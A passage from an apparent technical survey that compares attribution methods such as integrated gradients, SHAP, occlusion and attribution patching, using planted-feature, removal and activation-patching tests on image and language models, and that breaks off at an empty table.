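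### Why gradients highlight places with no signal

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) introduces BlockMNIST, a dataset for testing whether large gradients mark the evidence in a particular picture. Each picture has two blocks, stacked in random order: a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and a square pattern that is the same in every picture. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern almost never changed a prediction, so they were using the digit.

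The gradients nevertheless highlighted both the digit block and the pattern block. Shah and colleagues suspected what they call feature leakage, in which the gradient for one picture also marks places where the evidence appears in other pictures. To test this, they trained new networks on pictures that always had the digit at the top. The gradients of these networks highlighted the digit but not the pattern.

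They also proved a version of the result for very wide networks with a single hidden layer. In their simplified data, the signal occupies one of several possible positions and never appears at the others. The theorem concerns a classifier of the kind that training approaches if it converges. For every sample, the classifier's gradient is equally large at all positions where the signal could have been, and zero where it never appears.

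The gradient can also fail to locate the evidence in a linear model. Let $f = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$, where the sign of the output gives the class and exactly one input is 1 or −1 while the rest are 0. For the sample (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), the gradient is 1 in every position. This correctly measures the model's sensitivity, because a signal in any position would change the output, but it doesn't identify the third input as the only evidence in this sample.

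Integrated gradients (IG) with a zero baseline gives the desired answer, (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), but only because the empty positions match the baseline. The square pattern in BlockMNIST has nonzero pixels, so IG could give them positive and negative scores that cancel. Shah and colleagues focused on the plain gradient and didn't provide a ranking for IG.

Attributions for adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. This training repeatedly alters each picture, within a small limit, in whatever way most harms the prediction, and trains the network to classify it correctly anyway. The linear example suggests why this helps. If an attacker can change every input by 0.35, lowering all five takes the output from 1 to −0.75 and flips the class. Another model could treat any input between −0.35 and 0.35 as zero and count only the excess beyond that range. Its output for the sample is 0.65,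 and the attack reduces it to 0.30, so the class stays the same. Its gradient is 1 at the signal and 0 elsewhere, because the model can resist the attack only if small changes where there is no signal don't affect its output.

In a similar experiment with ten inputs and the same limit of 0.35, Shah and colleagues found that adversarial training did produce gradients concentrated on the signal. They left a fuller explanation to later work. Adversarial training produces a different model, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain a network already in use.

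### Simulations that reward different methods

In simulated data, the experimenter also decides what counts as the right answer, and this choice can determine which method scores best. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) divides the methods into four groups. The gradient and SmoothGrad measure model sensitivity. Gradient times input and LRP compare the input with a reference the formula fixes, usually zero. IG and DeepLIFT use a reference the user chooses. Shapley-based methods, including expected gradients and DeepSHAP, average over many references.

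Koenen and Wright trained networks on data whose outcome was the sum of separate effects from 12 features, plus noise. For each feature, they measured the correlation between its attribution scores and its built-in effects across 1,000 test samples. IG with the average record as its baseline had high correlations, about the same as those of SHAP and the other Shapley-based methods. Gradient times input and the basic form of LRP were close behind for linear effects but much worse for nonlinear ones. The gradient alone had correlations scattered around zero for continuous features.

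The same researchers then tested whether each method could identify which features mattered at all. Ten of the 20 features had no effect, and a method did well if its ten largest absolute scores in each sample belonged to the other ten. On this test, the gradient was almost perfect for linear effects, while IG with the average record as its baseline had clear weaknesses. IG gives a feature a score near zero when its value is close to the baseline, so an irrelevant feature can easily outrank an important one that is close to its average. DeepSHAP was the most reliable overall.

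The simulations contained no interactions between features, so the choice of path hardly mattered, and the first test could not have distinguished IG from Shapley values with the same reference. Koenen and Wright also left out correlated features, so they did not test the problems that suppressor variables cause.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* uses 100 simulated datasets of 64-pixel images. Two blobs on the left carry the class signal. A pattern unrelated to the class overlaps one of them and also covers the upper right corner. The pixels in that corner are suppressor variables, which a good linear classifier uses to cancel the pattern where it overlaps the blob. The ground truth includes only pixels associated with the class, so any importance assigned to the upper right corner counts as an error.

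The study measured success by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. LIME levelled off at around 0.6, SHAP and LRP were in the middle, and Pattern and its extension to neural networks, PatternNet, came close to 1. The study did not include IG or occlusion. But for a linear classifier, IG with a zero baseline gives the same scores as the basic LRP rule, so IG would probably have been in the middle too.

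PatternNet's maps for individual images barely resembled those images and looked much like its average map for the whole dataset. This didn't hurt its performance on the test, because the correct pixels were the same in every image. A method whose maps depend little on the particular image could therefore score best on a test of explanations for individual images.

A known answer can also describe the data correctly without describing what the model learned. In their Lorenz-63 study, Higgs and colleagues derived reference values from the true equations. The network's forecasts accounted for 99.99% of the variation in the outcome, but its gradients and IG scores differed most from the references in the stable regions, where its forecasts were best. Small errors don't grow quickly in those regions, so a network can forecast well there even if its slopes are wrong. Anyone who assumed the network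 had learned the true equations might have blamed the attribution method for the network's errors.

That study doesn't give IG an overall ranking either, because each formula has its own reference. The results also depended on how agreement was measured. Signs agreed with the matching reference 90% to 100% of the time, but they also agreed with a mismatched one 65% to 76% of the time, so testing signs alone would have made the wrong method look fairly good.

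### Are planted features too simple?

The main objection to these tests is that natural evidence is messier than a watermark or a made-up word. A model that recognises birds combines many weak, overlapping clues, and an attribution method that misses a planted artifact might still handle those clues well. *AttributionLab* (2023), which uses fully synthetic data, concedes that such settings can look primitive, but argues that they offer controlled conditions for examining a method before anyone relies on it.

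This is a good defence when a method fails. If IG with a zero baseline misses most of the words that determine BERT's answer, there is little reason to trust the same configuration with subtler evidence. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers first train a model that is certain to use a known feature and check that their chosen method highlights it. However, a failure may be due to the configuration rather than the method. Bastings and colleagues think another group found only 12% to 13% of planted words in film reviews because it had averaged the entries of the gradient vectors.

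Success on an easy test is weak evidence that a method will work on harder ones. On long film reviews, gradient times input found the single planted word in the LSTM every time, but its precision fell to 0.35 when the word needed a second one for context. Even many successes can't guarantee that IG or SHAP is reliable, because the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues also applies to spurious features.

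Planted tasks can also be harder than natural ones. Schwenke and Atzmueller suspect that XOR is rare in pictures and text, where an object usually has parts that must occur together (AND) and each part can take several forms (OR). On datasets that combined AND with OR, SHAP and feature permutation did especially well in the voting test, although IG had the lowest failure rate overall. So the overall ranking may understate how useful SHAP is on ordinary data.

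There is evidence that gradients fail on natural images in the same way as in the planted-feature test. Before building BlockMNIST, Shah and colleagues ranked the pixels of photographs from CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet by gradient size. They then trained some new networks on only the highest-ranked pixels and others on only the lowest-ranked. Whenever the images kept less than 40% of their pixels, the networks trained on the lowest-ranked pixels were more accurate. When the rankings came from adversarially trained networks, the highest-ranked pixels gave better accuracy, as the BlockMNIST results would suggest.

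## Removal tests that compare attribution methods

Tests with planted features need specially built data, but a removal test works on any trained model. Several groups have used removal tests on language models to compare IG with the plain gradient, attention and occlusion. Their rankings of these methods depend heavily on how they removed words and scored the result.

### Deletion, insertion and related measures

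Suppose a review classifier computes

$$f = 0.4x_1 + 0.6\,(x_2 + x_3 - x_2x_3)$$

where each $x_i$ is 1 if a certain word is present and 0 if it is absent. The word $x_1$ adds 0.4. Either of the other two adds 0.6, and having both adds nothing more. A review with all three words gets an output of 1.

Deletion and insertion scores, like those reported earlier for images, are areas under curves that plot the model's output as a tester removes or adds features in ranked order. The table compares the rankings $x_1, x_2, x_3$ and $x_2, x_1, x_3$, with each curve's horizontal axis scaled to a width of 1.

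| Curve | Start | One word | Two words | Three words | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, $x_1$ first | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Deletion, $x_2$ first | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Insertion, $x_1$ first | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Insertion, $x_2$ first | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |

Ranking $x_1$ first scores better on deletion, where a lower area is better, but worse on insertion, where a higher area is better. Neither ranking is wrong. Deletion favours $x_1$ because it is the only word that lowers the output when removed alone, while insertion favours $x_2$ because it produces more of the output when present alone.

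The text benchmark ERASER made two metrics standard in 2020, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which use fixed points on these curves. Comprehensiveness is the drop in output after removing the top-ranked words, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those words, so lower is better, although many later studies rescale it so that higher is better. When only one word is removed or kept, $x_1$ has a comprehensiveness of 0.4 and a sufficiency of 0.6, while $x_2$ has 0 and 0.4.

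Infidelity, the squared-error measure that Yeh and colleagues defined, uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Minimising it is an ordinary least-squares problem. If $\Delta_I$ is the drop in output that a random change $I$ causes, the solution is

$$a^* = \big(\mathbb{E}[I I^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[I\,\Delta_I]$$

whenever the inverse exists. In the review example, IG gives scores of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and occlusion gives 0.4, 0 and 0.

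| Words removed at random | Infidelity of IG | Infidelity of occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.06 | 0 |
| Two | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| All three | 0 | 0.36 |

As in the suppressor example earlier, all these tests check an attribution against the model rather than the data.

### Lost evidence or a strange input

The main defect of removal tests is that the output may drop because the altered input is strange rather than because evidence was lost. This problem led Sundararajan and colleagues to prefer axioms.

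The result of a removal test can depend heavily on how it removes words. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, kept the 20% of words that attention ranked highest in short film reviews and deleted or replaced the rest. They then checked how often GPT-2 kept more of its original prediction than it did with an equal number of random words. The attention words did better 60% of the time when the other words were deleted, but only 13% of the time when the others were replaced with a padding or "unknown word" symbol. The model and the way of choosing words were the same, so the difference came from how the symbols affected GPT-2.

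Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining as a remedy in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked share of pixels in each image with an average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy on altered test images.
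4. Repeat with other shares, and with random pixels as a control.

The new network was trained on images with grey patches, so the patches no longer cause errors by being unfamiliar. If its accuracy falls, the missing pixels probably held information that the remaining ones lack. Removing the pixels that the gradient or IG ranked highest lowered accuracy no more than removing random ones. Only methods that combine many noisy gradients by squaring them or taking their variance picked out pixels whose removal lowered accuracy more than random removal did.

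But ROAR tests a different model from the one being explained. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal and the original model returns $x_1$. A faithful attribution assigns all importance to $x_1$. A model retrained without $x_1$ can use $x_2$ and lose no accuracy, so the faithful attribution scores as badly as one that picked an irrelevant feature. ROAR is better suited to finding which features hold information that the others lack. In images, the replaced pixels can also trace an object's outline, which gives the retrained model a clue to the class.

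F-Fidelity, a variant that needs less computation, fine-tunes the existing model on altered inputs. Basu and Chakraborty object that this shows how the model would behave if it could handle such inputs, whereas an auditor needs to know how the model in use behaves. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, avoid the problem by training with masks from the start. Steerling-8B learns by filling in masked words, so masked inputs resemble its training data. It comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. This is a reasonable option for someone choosing a model, but it doesn't help explain one already in use.

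Another approach is to average over plausible replacements. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, compare the probability of a response $r$ given the full prompt $p$ with its average probability when one word could have been anything:

$$a_i = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_v P(v \mid \text{other words})\,P(r \mid p \text{ with } v \text{ at position } i)}$$

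The model itself supplies the weights, so likely replacements count most. But predictable words can never score highly. If the other words make the actual word 90% likely, the denominator is at least 0.9 times the numerator, and the score can't exceed 0.11, even if any other word there would make the response impossible.

### When the test and the method share a replacement

A test can also favour methods that remove features the same way it does, as Blur IG's good results on a test that blurred pixels suggested. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) provide a useful check by measuring both deletion and coverage of known answers. They inserted the words "Unrelated sentence." between the real sentences of maths word problems. Coverage is the share of real sentences that receive between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the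 attribution.

The study's deletion test replaces sentences one after another with the end-of-text symbol. The study's occlusion method replaces a single sentence at a time with the same symbol, and its version of IG uses that symbol as the baseline.

| Model | Coverage, IG | Coverage, occlusion | Deletion, IG | Deletion, occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3B | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
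| Llama 3, 8B | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Qwen 3, 4B | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Qwen 3, 8B | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Higher coverage and lower deletion scores are better. On both Qwen models, IG covered at least twice as many of the real sentences as occlusion but scored worse on deletion, though only slightly on the larger model (0.204 against 0.195). Occlusion has a built-in advantage on deletion, because it ranks sentences by almost the same drop that the deletion test measures in its first step. Coverage has its own bias, because it assumes that the model relies on every real sentence about equally.

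Walker and Ewetz mainly wanted to test their own method, CAGE, which handles answers that depend on earlier steps. Suppose a model's final sentence depends 80% on an intermediate sentence it wrote and 20% on the second sentence of the prompt, and the intermediate sentence depends entirely on the first sentence of the prompt. Standard practice counts only direct effects on the final sentence, so the first prompt sentence gets no credit. CAGE gives it the 80%. In all 40 deletion comparisons on the maths problems, CAGE improved the score of the underlying method, by 16% on average. These comparisons are more convincing than most self-evaluations because each one compares a method with and without CAGE. However, CAGE sets negative scores to zero, so it can't show that a sentence counted against an answer.

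### Equalising how much text remains

"Soft" tests scale the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and keep each word with a probability equal to its score, which avoids cutting a ranking at an arbitrary point. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this procedure is seriously flawed because a method can do better just by keeping more words. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average while IG kept 18, because IG gave most words scores near zero. As a result, random scores beat IG on soft sufficiency, 0.132 to 0.089.

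Their correction raises every score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, scores of 0.25 and 0.81 keep 53% of the words on average. Taking their square roots, 0.5 and 0.9, raises this to 70% without changing the ranking. Huang and Chan repeated the test for targets from 5% to 95% and computed the area under the resulting curve.

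The tests used Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on five datasets: two of film reviews, one of yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ), one of questions about stories, and one of biographies. The table averages the results over the two models. The soft measures cover all five datasets, while deletion and insertion cover only the film reviews and BoolQ. The deletion and insertion scores measure how often the predicted class flips, so higher is better for deletion and lower is better for insertion. Value Zeroing is a form of occlusion that sets a word's internal representation to zero.

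| Method | Soft sufficiency (higher is better) | Soft comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Deletion (higher is better) | Insertion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, last layer | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Gradient | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Gradient times input | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| IG, 16 steps | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
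| Grad-ELLM | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Random scores | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.22 |

When the amount of text was equal, the established methods were nearly tied on soft sufficiency, and all of them beat random scores. On soft comprehensiveness, attention and Value Zeroing did no better than random scores, and with the larger Llama 3.1 70B, IG scored slightly below random (0.366 against 0.377). On sufficiency, the methods beat random scores only when more than about half the text remained. Huang and Chan couldn't tell whether this was because the model needs context or because the methods misordered the top words.

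Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention, is Huang and Chan's own method. Its lead on soft comprehensiveness is weaker than it looks. They chose the best-performing number of layers for each dataset and model, and the other methods had no such tuning. For one of the two smaller models, the lead also comes mainly from BoolQ, where scores run from about 1.6 to 2.4, while scores on the other datasets stay below 1. Without BoolQ, attention and Value Zeroing both score higher than Grad-ELLM on that model.

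IG was also at a disadvantage because Huang and Chan used 16 steps to save memory, while Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300. Huang and Chan don't report whether the attributions summed to the right total.

### Random words as a control

Basu and Chakraborty's ICE test compares each explanation with 50 random word sets of the same size. An explanation's win rate is the share of these sets that it beats, so 50% is no better than chance. Grundy's gene-replacement test uses random genes in the same way. Basu and Chakraborty also repeat the test with different ways of removing words, including deleting them and replacing them with words from other examples, excluding words that obviously indicate a class.

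One comparison of attention and gradients covered seven language models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B, and four tasks. With deletion as the removal procedure, attention had a higher win rate than the gradient in 25 of the 28 model-task combinations. Changing the procedure could reverse the order, as it did for Llama 3.2 3B on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

| Method | Win rate, other words deleted | Win rate, other words replaced |
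|---|---|---|
| Attention | 86% | 43% |
| Gradient | 84% | 83% |

Both methods appeared to work well when words were deleted, with attention slightly better, but attention appeared worse than chance when the words were replaced. Switching between deletion and replacement moved five of the 28 attention results across the researchers' 55% threshold for positive evidence. Deletion more often gave the higher rate on short texts, while replacement usually did on long film reviews, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review leaves barely readable text.

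In 18 of the 56 deletion results the win rate was below 50%, and 14 of those were for gradients. Basu and Chakraborty call such explanations "anti-faithful" and say they mislead users. The label is fair for GPT-2's gradients on the sentence-pair task, where the win rate was 29.5%, but it also covers rates such as 49.6%, which are hardly different from chance. In a separate check of GPT-2 on the same task, the gradient's win rate was 15% with one prompt wording and 69% with another.

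IG appears only in their tests of BERT, because it needed too much memory on the models with seven billion or more parameters. It came second to LIME on short film reviews and last of four methods on long ones, where the gradient came first. IG did not beat random words significantly on any example in the five datasets. The statistics may partly explain this. With 100 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. The correction they describe for testing 500 examples at once, with a false-discovery limit of 10%, then gives either no significant examples or at least 50, so IG could have beaten every random set on 49 reviews and still have a rate of 0%.

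### Explanations that models write themselves

Basu and Chakraborty also applied both random controls and ERASER-style scores to the reasoning steps that ten language models wrote before answering. They removed sentences from the reasoning and measured the effect on the answer. On a sentiment task, removing the steps that the test singled out gave Llama 70B a high comprehensiveness score of 0.86, but those steps scored higher than only 20% of random selections.

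The raw score and the random control disagreed in 44% of the 120 combinations of model, task and measure. In nearly all of these cases, the raw score was favourable and the control was not, because removing almost any sentence disrupts the answer. Written reasoning is therefore not a safe standard for judging IG. The experiment doesn't show whether written reasoning or IG attributions are more faithful, because it never scored both on the same predictions.

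Human judgement isn't a substitute for these tests either. For three models on the sentence-pair task, an explanation's overlap with the words people had marked as important was almost uncorrelated with its win rate (absolute correlation below 0.04).

### How curvature limits the gradient

The gradient can predict the effect of removing words only as far as the model is close to linear. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, give a bound on the error. Let $g$ be the log-probability of the next word, $x_R$ the input with a set of words masked, and $\Delta = x - x_R$ the resulting change in the numbers that represent those words. If $g$ is smooth, then

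$$\Big|g(x) - g(x_R) - \nabla g(x_R)\cdot\Delta\Big| = \tfrac12\,\big|\Delta^\top H \Delta\big| \le \tfrac12\,\lVert H\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives at some point between the two inputs and $\lVert H\rVert$ is its largest curvature in any direction. If $\Delta$ has length 2 and the curvature is 0.5, the error is at most 1, which still allows the predicted probability to be wrong by a factor of 2.7. The bound concerns the gradient as a predictor of removals, not as a measure of model sensitivity.

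Pramanik and colleagues also state that the error must be at least $\tfrac12\mu\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ if every eigenvalue of $H$ has absolute value $\mu$ or more. This is false when the eigenvalues have different signs. For $g = x_1^2 - x_2^2$ with masked input (0, 0) and full input (1, 1), $\mu$ is 2 and the bound gives a minimum error of 2. But $g$ is 0 at both points and its gradient at (0, 0) is 0, so the gradient predicts the change with an error of 0.

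HETA, the paper's own method, scores a word by adding a measure of curvature to the change in the model's prediction when that word is masked, then multiplying the sum by a weight based on attention. The masking term is a form of occlusion, so removal tests are likely to favour HETA. The table shows two tests that both use GPT-J and the same dataset of long-range word associations. Higher is better in both columns. ReAGent replaces words with another model's suggestions, ContextCite fits a linear model to the effects of removing parts of the text, and attention rollout combines attention across layers.

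| Method | Soft comprehensiveness | Area over the deletion curve |
|---|---|---|
| HETA | 10.3 | 0.60 |
| IG | 1.87 | 0.52 |
| ReAGent | 1.68 | 0.57 |
| ContextCite | 1.42 | 0.54 |
| Attention rollout | 0.41 | 0.53 |

HETA's score is more than five times IG's on one test and 15% higher on the other. IG ranks second of these five methods on one test and last on the other. IG beats ReAGent on soft comprehensiveness for all three datasets on both GPT-J and Phi-3, although Pramanik and colleagues describe ReAGent as consistently second. They used soft measures without equalising the amount of text that remained, which could account for part of HETA's large lead. They also say that retraining tests such as ROAR gave the same overall ranking, but they report no figures.

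### Why methods disagree about one prediction

Attribution methods can be compared without a removal test by checking whether their explanations agree. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared the gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad, IG, LIME and KernelSHAP on tables, text and images, and found that they often disagreed. Its simplest measure is the share of top-ranked features that two explanations have in common, and stricter measures also require the same order or the same sign. Two methods that largely agreed on which features were important could still rank them differently.

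Newer work finds the same problem in language models. In one of Basu and Chakraborty's examples, which applies a sentiment model to a favourable film review, attention highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive" while the gradient highlights "a" and "movie". Such disagreement isn't limited to text, since Higgs and colleagues found near-zero correlations between signed gradients and LRP.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju's *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) best explains why this happens. It argues that these methods all fit a linear function to the model, but each uses a different neighbourhood of inputs and may match either the model's outputs or its gradients.

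| Method | Neighbourhood | What the linear function matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Points extremely close to the input | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise around the input | Slopes |
| IG | The straight line from baseline to input | Slopes |
| Occlusion | Inputs with one feature removed | Outputs |
| LIME | Inputs with random features removed, weighted towards the original | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Inputs with random features removed, using Shapley weights | Outputs |

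For IG, the fit chooses a single list of slopes $w$ to minimise

$$\int_0^1 \big\lVert \nabla f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big) - w \big\rVert^2\, d\alpha$$

The mean minimises squared error, so $w$ is the average gradient in the IG formula.

The review classifier shows how much the scores can depend on the neighbourhood. A linear function fitted to the effects of removing one word gives scores of 0.4, 0 and 0, while one fitted to the effects of removing two words gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3. Both fits are exact in their own neighbourhoods, but $x_1$ is the most important word in the first and the least important in the second.

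Han and colleagues proved that no method can be best in every neighbourhood. Disagreement between methods therefore doesn't show that one of them is broken. Averaging their attributions has no clear meaning, because the average needn't fit any neighbourhood well. A user has to decide which changes to the input matter, then choose the method that fits the model for those changes.

### What an explanation costs

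Huang and Chan timed each method on film reviews.

| Method | Seconds, Llama 8B | Seconds, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Gradient | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Gradient times input | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.95 | 1.35 |
| IG, 16 steps | 6.45 | 9.05 |
| ReAGent | 17.50 | 18.70 |
| Value Zeroing | 45.20 | 47.80 |

IG took about ten times as long as a single gradient. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of steps, so 100 steps would take around 40 seconds on Llama. Occlusion needs one run per word, so it is slow on long texts, though it is practical when the units are sentences. A Shapley estimate from 2,000 subsets would need 2,000 runs regardless of the number of words. None of these four language-model comparisons includes SHAP, so how it would rank is unknown.

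HETA took 455 seconds for 1,000 texts of 512 tokens (words or parts of words) on GPT-J, and 1,230 seconds for texts four times as long. These times aren't comparable with Huang and Chan's because they come from a different machine that processed texts in batches.

### Which rankings hold up

Established methods beat random scores most consistently when the test measures how well the top words preserve a prediction. In Huang and Chan's tests of the two smaller models, they did so on every dataset for both soft sufficiency and insertion. They did not do so consistently when the top words were removed. On Llama 8B, IG did worse than random scores at deletion on both film-review datasets, and its average was better than random only because of BoolQ.

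Occlusion usually beats IG on deletion tests. It did so in seven of Walker and Ewetz's eight comparisons on their main probability measure, across three datasets, and Value Zeroing beat IG on average for both of Huang and Chan's smaller models. This is weak evidence that occlusion is better in general, because a deletion test is a series of occlusions. On coverage of the real sentences, the order was reversed for three of four models.

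There is little evidence that IG's extra computation improves its attributions on these language models. Gradient times input did better on deletion and insertion for both smaller models with about a tenth of the computation, and no method was consistently best on the soft measures. Bastings and colleagues found that raising the number of IG steps from 100 to 1,000 hardly changed its results on planted words, though more steps might still help on these models.

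Whether attention or the gradient does better depends on the task. On both film-review datasets, attention did better than the gradient on the deletion and insertion tests for both Llama 8B and Mistral. On BoolQ, where models answer questions about a passage, the gradient did better on both tests for both models. A developer who chose a method based on the film-review results would have picked the weaker one for BoolQ.

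## Checks against interventions inside language models

A removal test on a prompt deletes or replaces words, and the odd text that results may itself affect the model's output. Researchers can make a better replacement inside the model. Each component, such as an attention head (which moves information between words), outputs a list of numbers called its activation. In activation patching, researchers replace this activation with the one the same component produced on a different prompt, run the rest of the model, and measure how the output changes. This gives the true effect of a defined intervention, so researchers can use it to check gradient-based estimates.

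In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda illustrates patching with two prompts for GPT-2 Small. In the first, John and Mary go to the store and John gives the bag to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". In the second, Mary gives the bag, so the next word should be "John". Nanda runs the model on the second prompt, replaces one activation with its value from the first, and measures how far the answer moves back towards "Mary", using the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". Most of the studies below use this task, known as indirect object identification (IOI).

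Some projects patch in zeros or dataset averages instead of activations from another prompt. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites the objection that both take the model too far from activations it could actually have. An activation from another prompt is a value the component does produce, although it may never occur alongside the other activations in an ordinary run.

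The drawback is the amount of computation required, because every component needs its own run. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

### Estimating the effect from gradients

Nanda's cheaper alternative, attribution patching, estimates the effect as

$$\hat\Delta = (a' - a)\cdot\nabla M(a)$$

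Here $a$ is the component's activation in the current run, $a'$ is the replacement, and $M$ is the output measure as a function of that activation. Apart from the sign, the formula is gradient times input with the other prompt's activation as the baseline instead of zero. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to compute it for every component. Nanda estimates a speedup of about 30,000 times for the attention heads of GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt.

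Suppose $M(a) = a^2$ and the patch moves $a$ from 1 to 3.

| Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|
| Activation patching: $3^2 - 1^2$ | 8 |
| Gradient at the start: $2 \times 2$ | 4 |
| Gradient at the end: $6 \times 2$ | 12 |
| IG, average gradient: $4 \times 2$ | 8 |

In practice, IG uses a finite number of steps. With five steps, taking the gradient at the end of each step gives 8.8, while taking it at the midpoint gives exactly 8. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses midpoints because they reduce the error without extra computation.

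IG helps most when the gradient at the start is zero. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, point out that this always happens with the KL divergence, a popular measure of how far the model's predictions have moved from the original ones. The KL divergence is zero before any patch and can't be negative, so the unpatched run is at a minimum, where the gradient is zero, and attribution patching scores every component 0. IG avoids this, as it did in the saturation example, because it also uses gradients farther along the path.

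### One component or many

When only one component changes, integrated gradients (IG) gives its exact effect, because completeness assigns that component the whole change in output. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, calculate that running IG separately for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B, with ten steps per head, takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Activation patching would give the same answers with 1,024 forward runs, so running IG this way takes more computation than the intervention it estimates.

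The practical version, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), changes all the components together, so it can score every connection between them with one set of steps. Its scores mix the components' separate effects with their interactions, as in the earlier example of the spam filter that needed both words. Let $M = ab$, with both $a$ and $b$ moving from 1 to 3. Patching either one alone raises the output from 1 to 3, an effect of 2. Patching both raises it to 9, an effect of 8. IG multiplies each component's change of 2 by the other's average value along the joint path, also 2, so each component scores 4. The scores add up to the joint effect of 8, but each is twice the effect of patching that component alone and less than the 6 that a component adds when it is patched second.

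The version of EAP-IG in *Beyond Patching* (2026) interpolates between the two prompts' word embeddings, the numbers that represent the words, and this can cause an error even with one component. For example, if an input $x$ moves from 0 to 1, with $a = x^2$ and $M = a^2$, then patching $a$ from 0 to 1 changes $M$ by 1. But equal steps in $x$ sample small values of $a$ too often, so the average gradient of $M$ with respect to $a$, and therefore the estimate, is 2/3.

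Changing everything together is less of a flaw in an attribution method when the test does the same. Researchers often look for a circuit, a small part of the model that can still do a task when they patch the rest. Zhang and Wang compared circuits on six model-task pairs. EAP-IG recovered more of the model's performance than the plain gradient version on all six, but it did better on only three when measured by how far the circuit's behaviour deviates from the full model's.

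### How closely the estimates match

Zhang and Wang also compared estimates for single components with the results of activation patching. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. IG moves one head at a time. The method in the last column adds the model's curvature to the gradient at each of five steps. On $a^2$, one such step would be enough, because the curvature term adds the missing 4.

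| Model and task | Attribution patching | IG, 10 steps | Curvature correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, IOI | 14.8% | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| Pythia 410M, IOI | 22.3% | 17.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-2, choosing a later year | 44.1% | 33.0% | 23.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7% | 40.6% | 40.7% |
| Pythia 410M, facts | 68.7% | 63.9% | 64.4% |

IG had a lower error than attribution patching on all nine pairs where Zhang and Wang tried it. In theory, its remaining errors should vanish as the number of steps grows, but on Pythia's IOI task, 35 steps gave an error of 18.5%, slightly more than ten steps did. Too few steps can't explain this, and Zhang and Wang don't give another explanation. The improvements in the table are therefore easier to trust than the absolute errors.

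The correction also has a weakness in its fast form, which calculates the curvature term for all components at once and so can bring back the error caused by moving them together. On $M = ab$, the gradient at the start correctly gives each component an effect of 2, but the fast correction adds another 2 to each.

Agreement also depends on the kind of component. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) measured correlations with activation patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts, for attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream. MLP layers process each word's position separately, and the residual stream is the running total to which the attention and MLP layers add their outputs. Each cell gives the correlation for attribution patching, then for RelP, the method the paper introduces.

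| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
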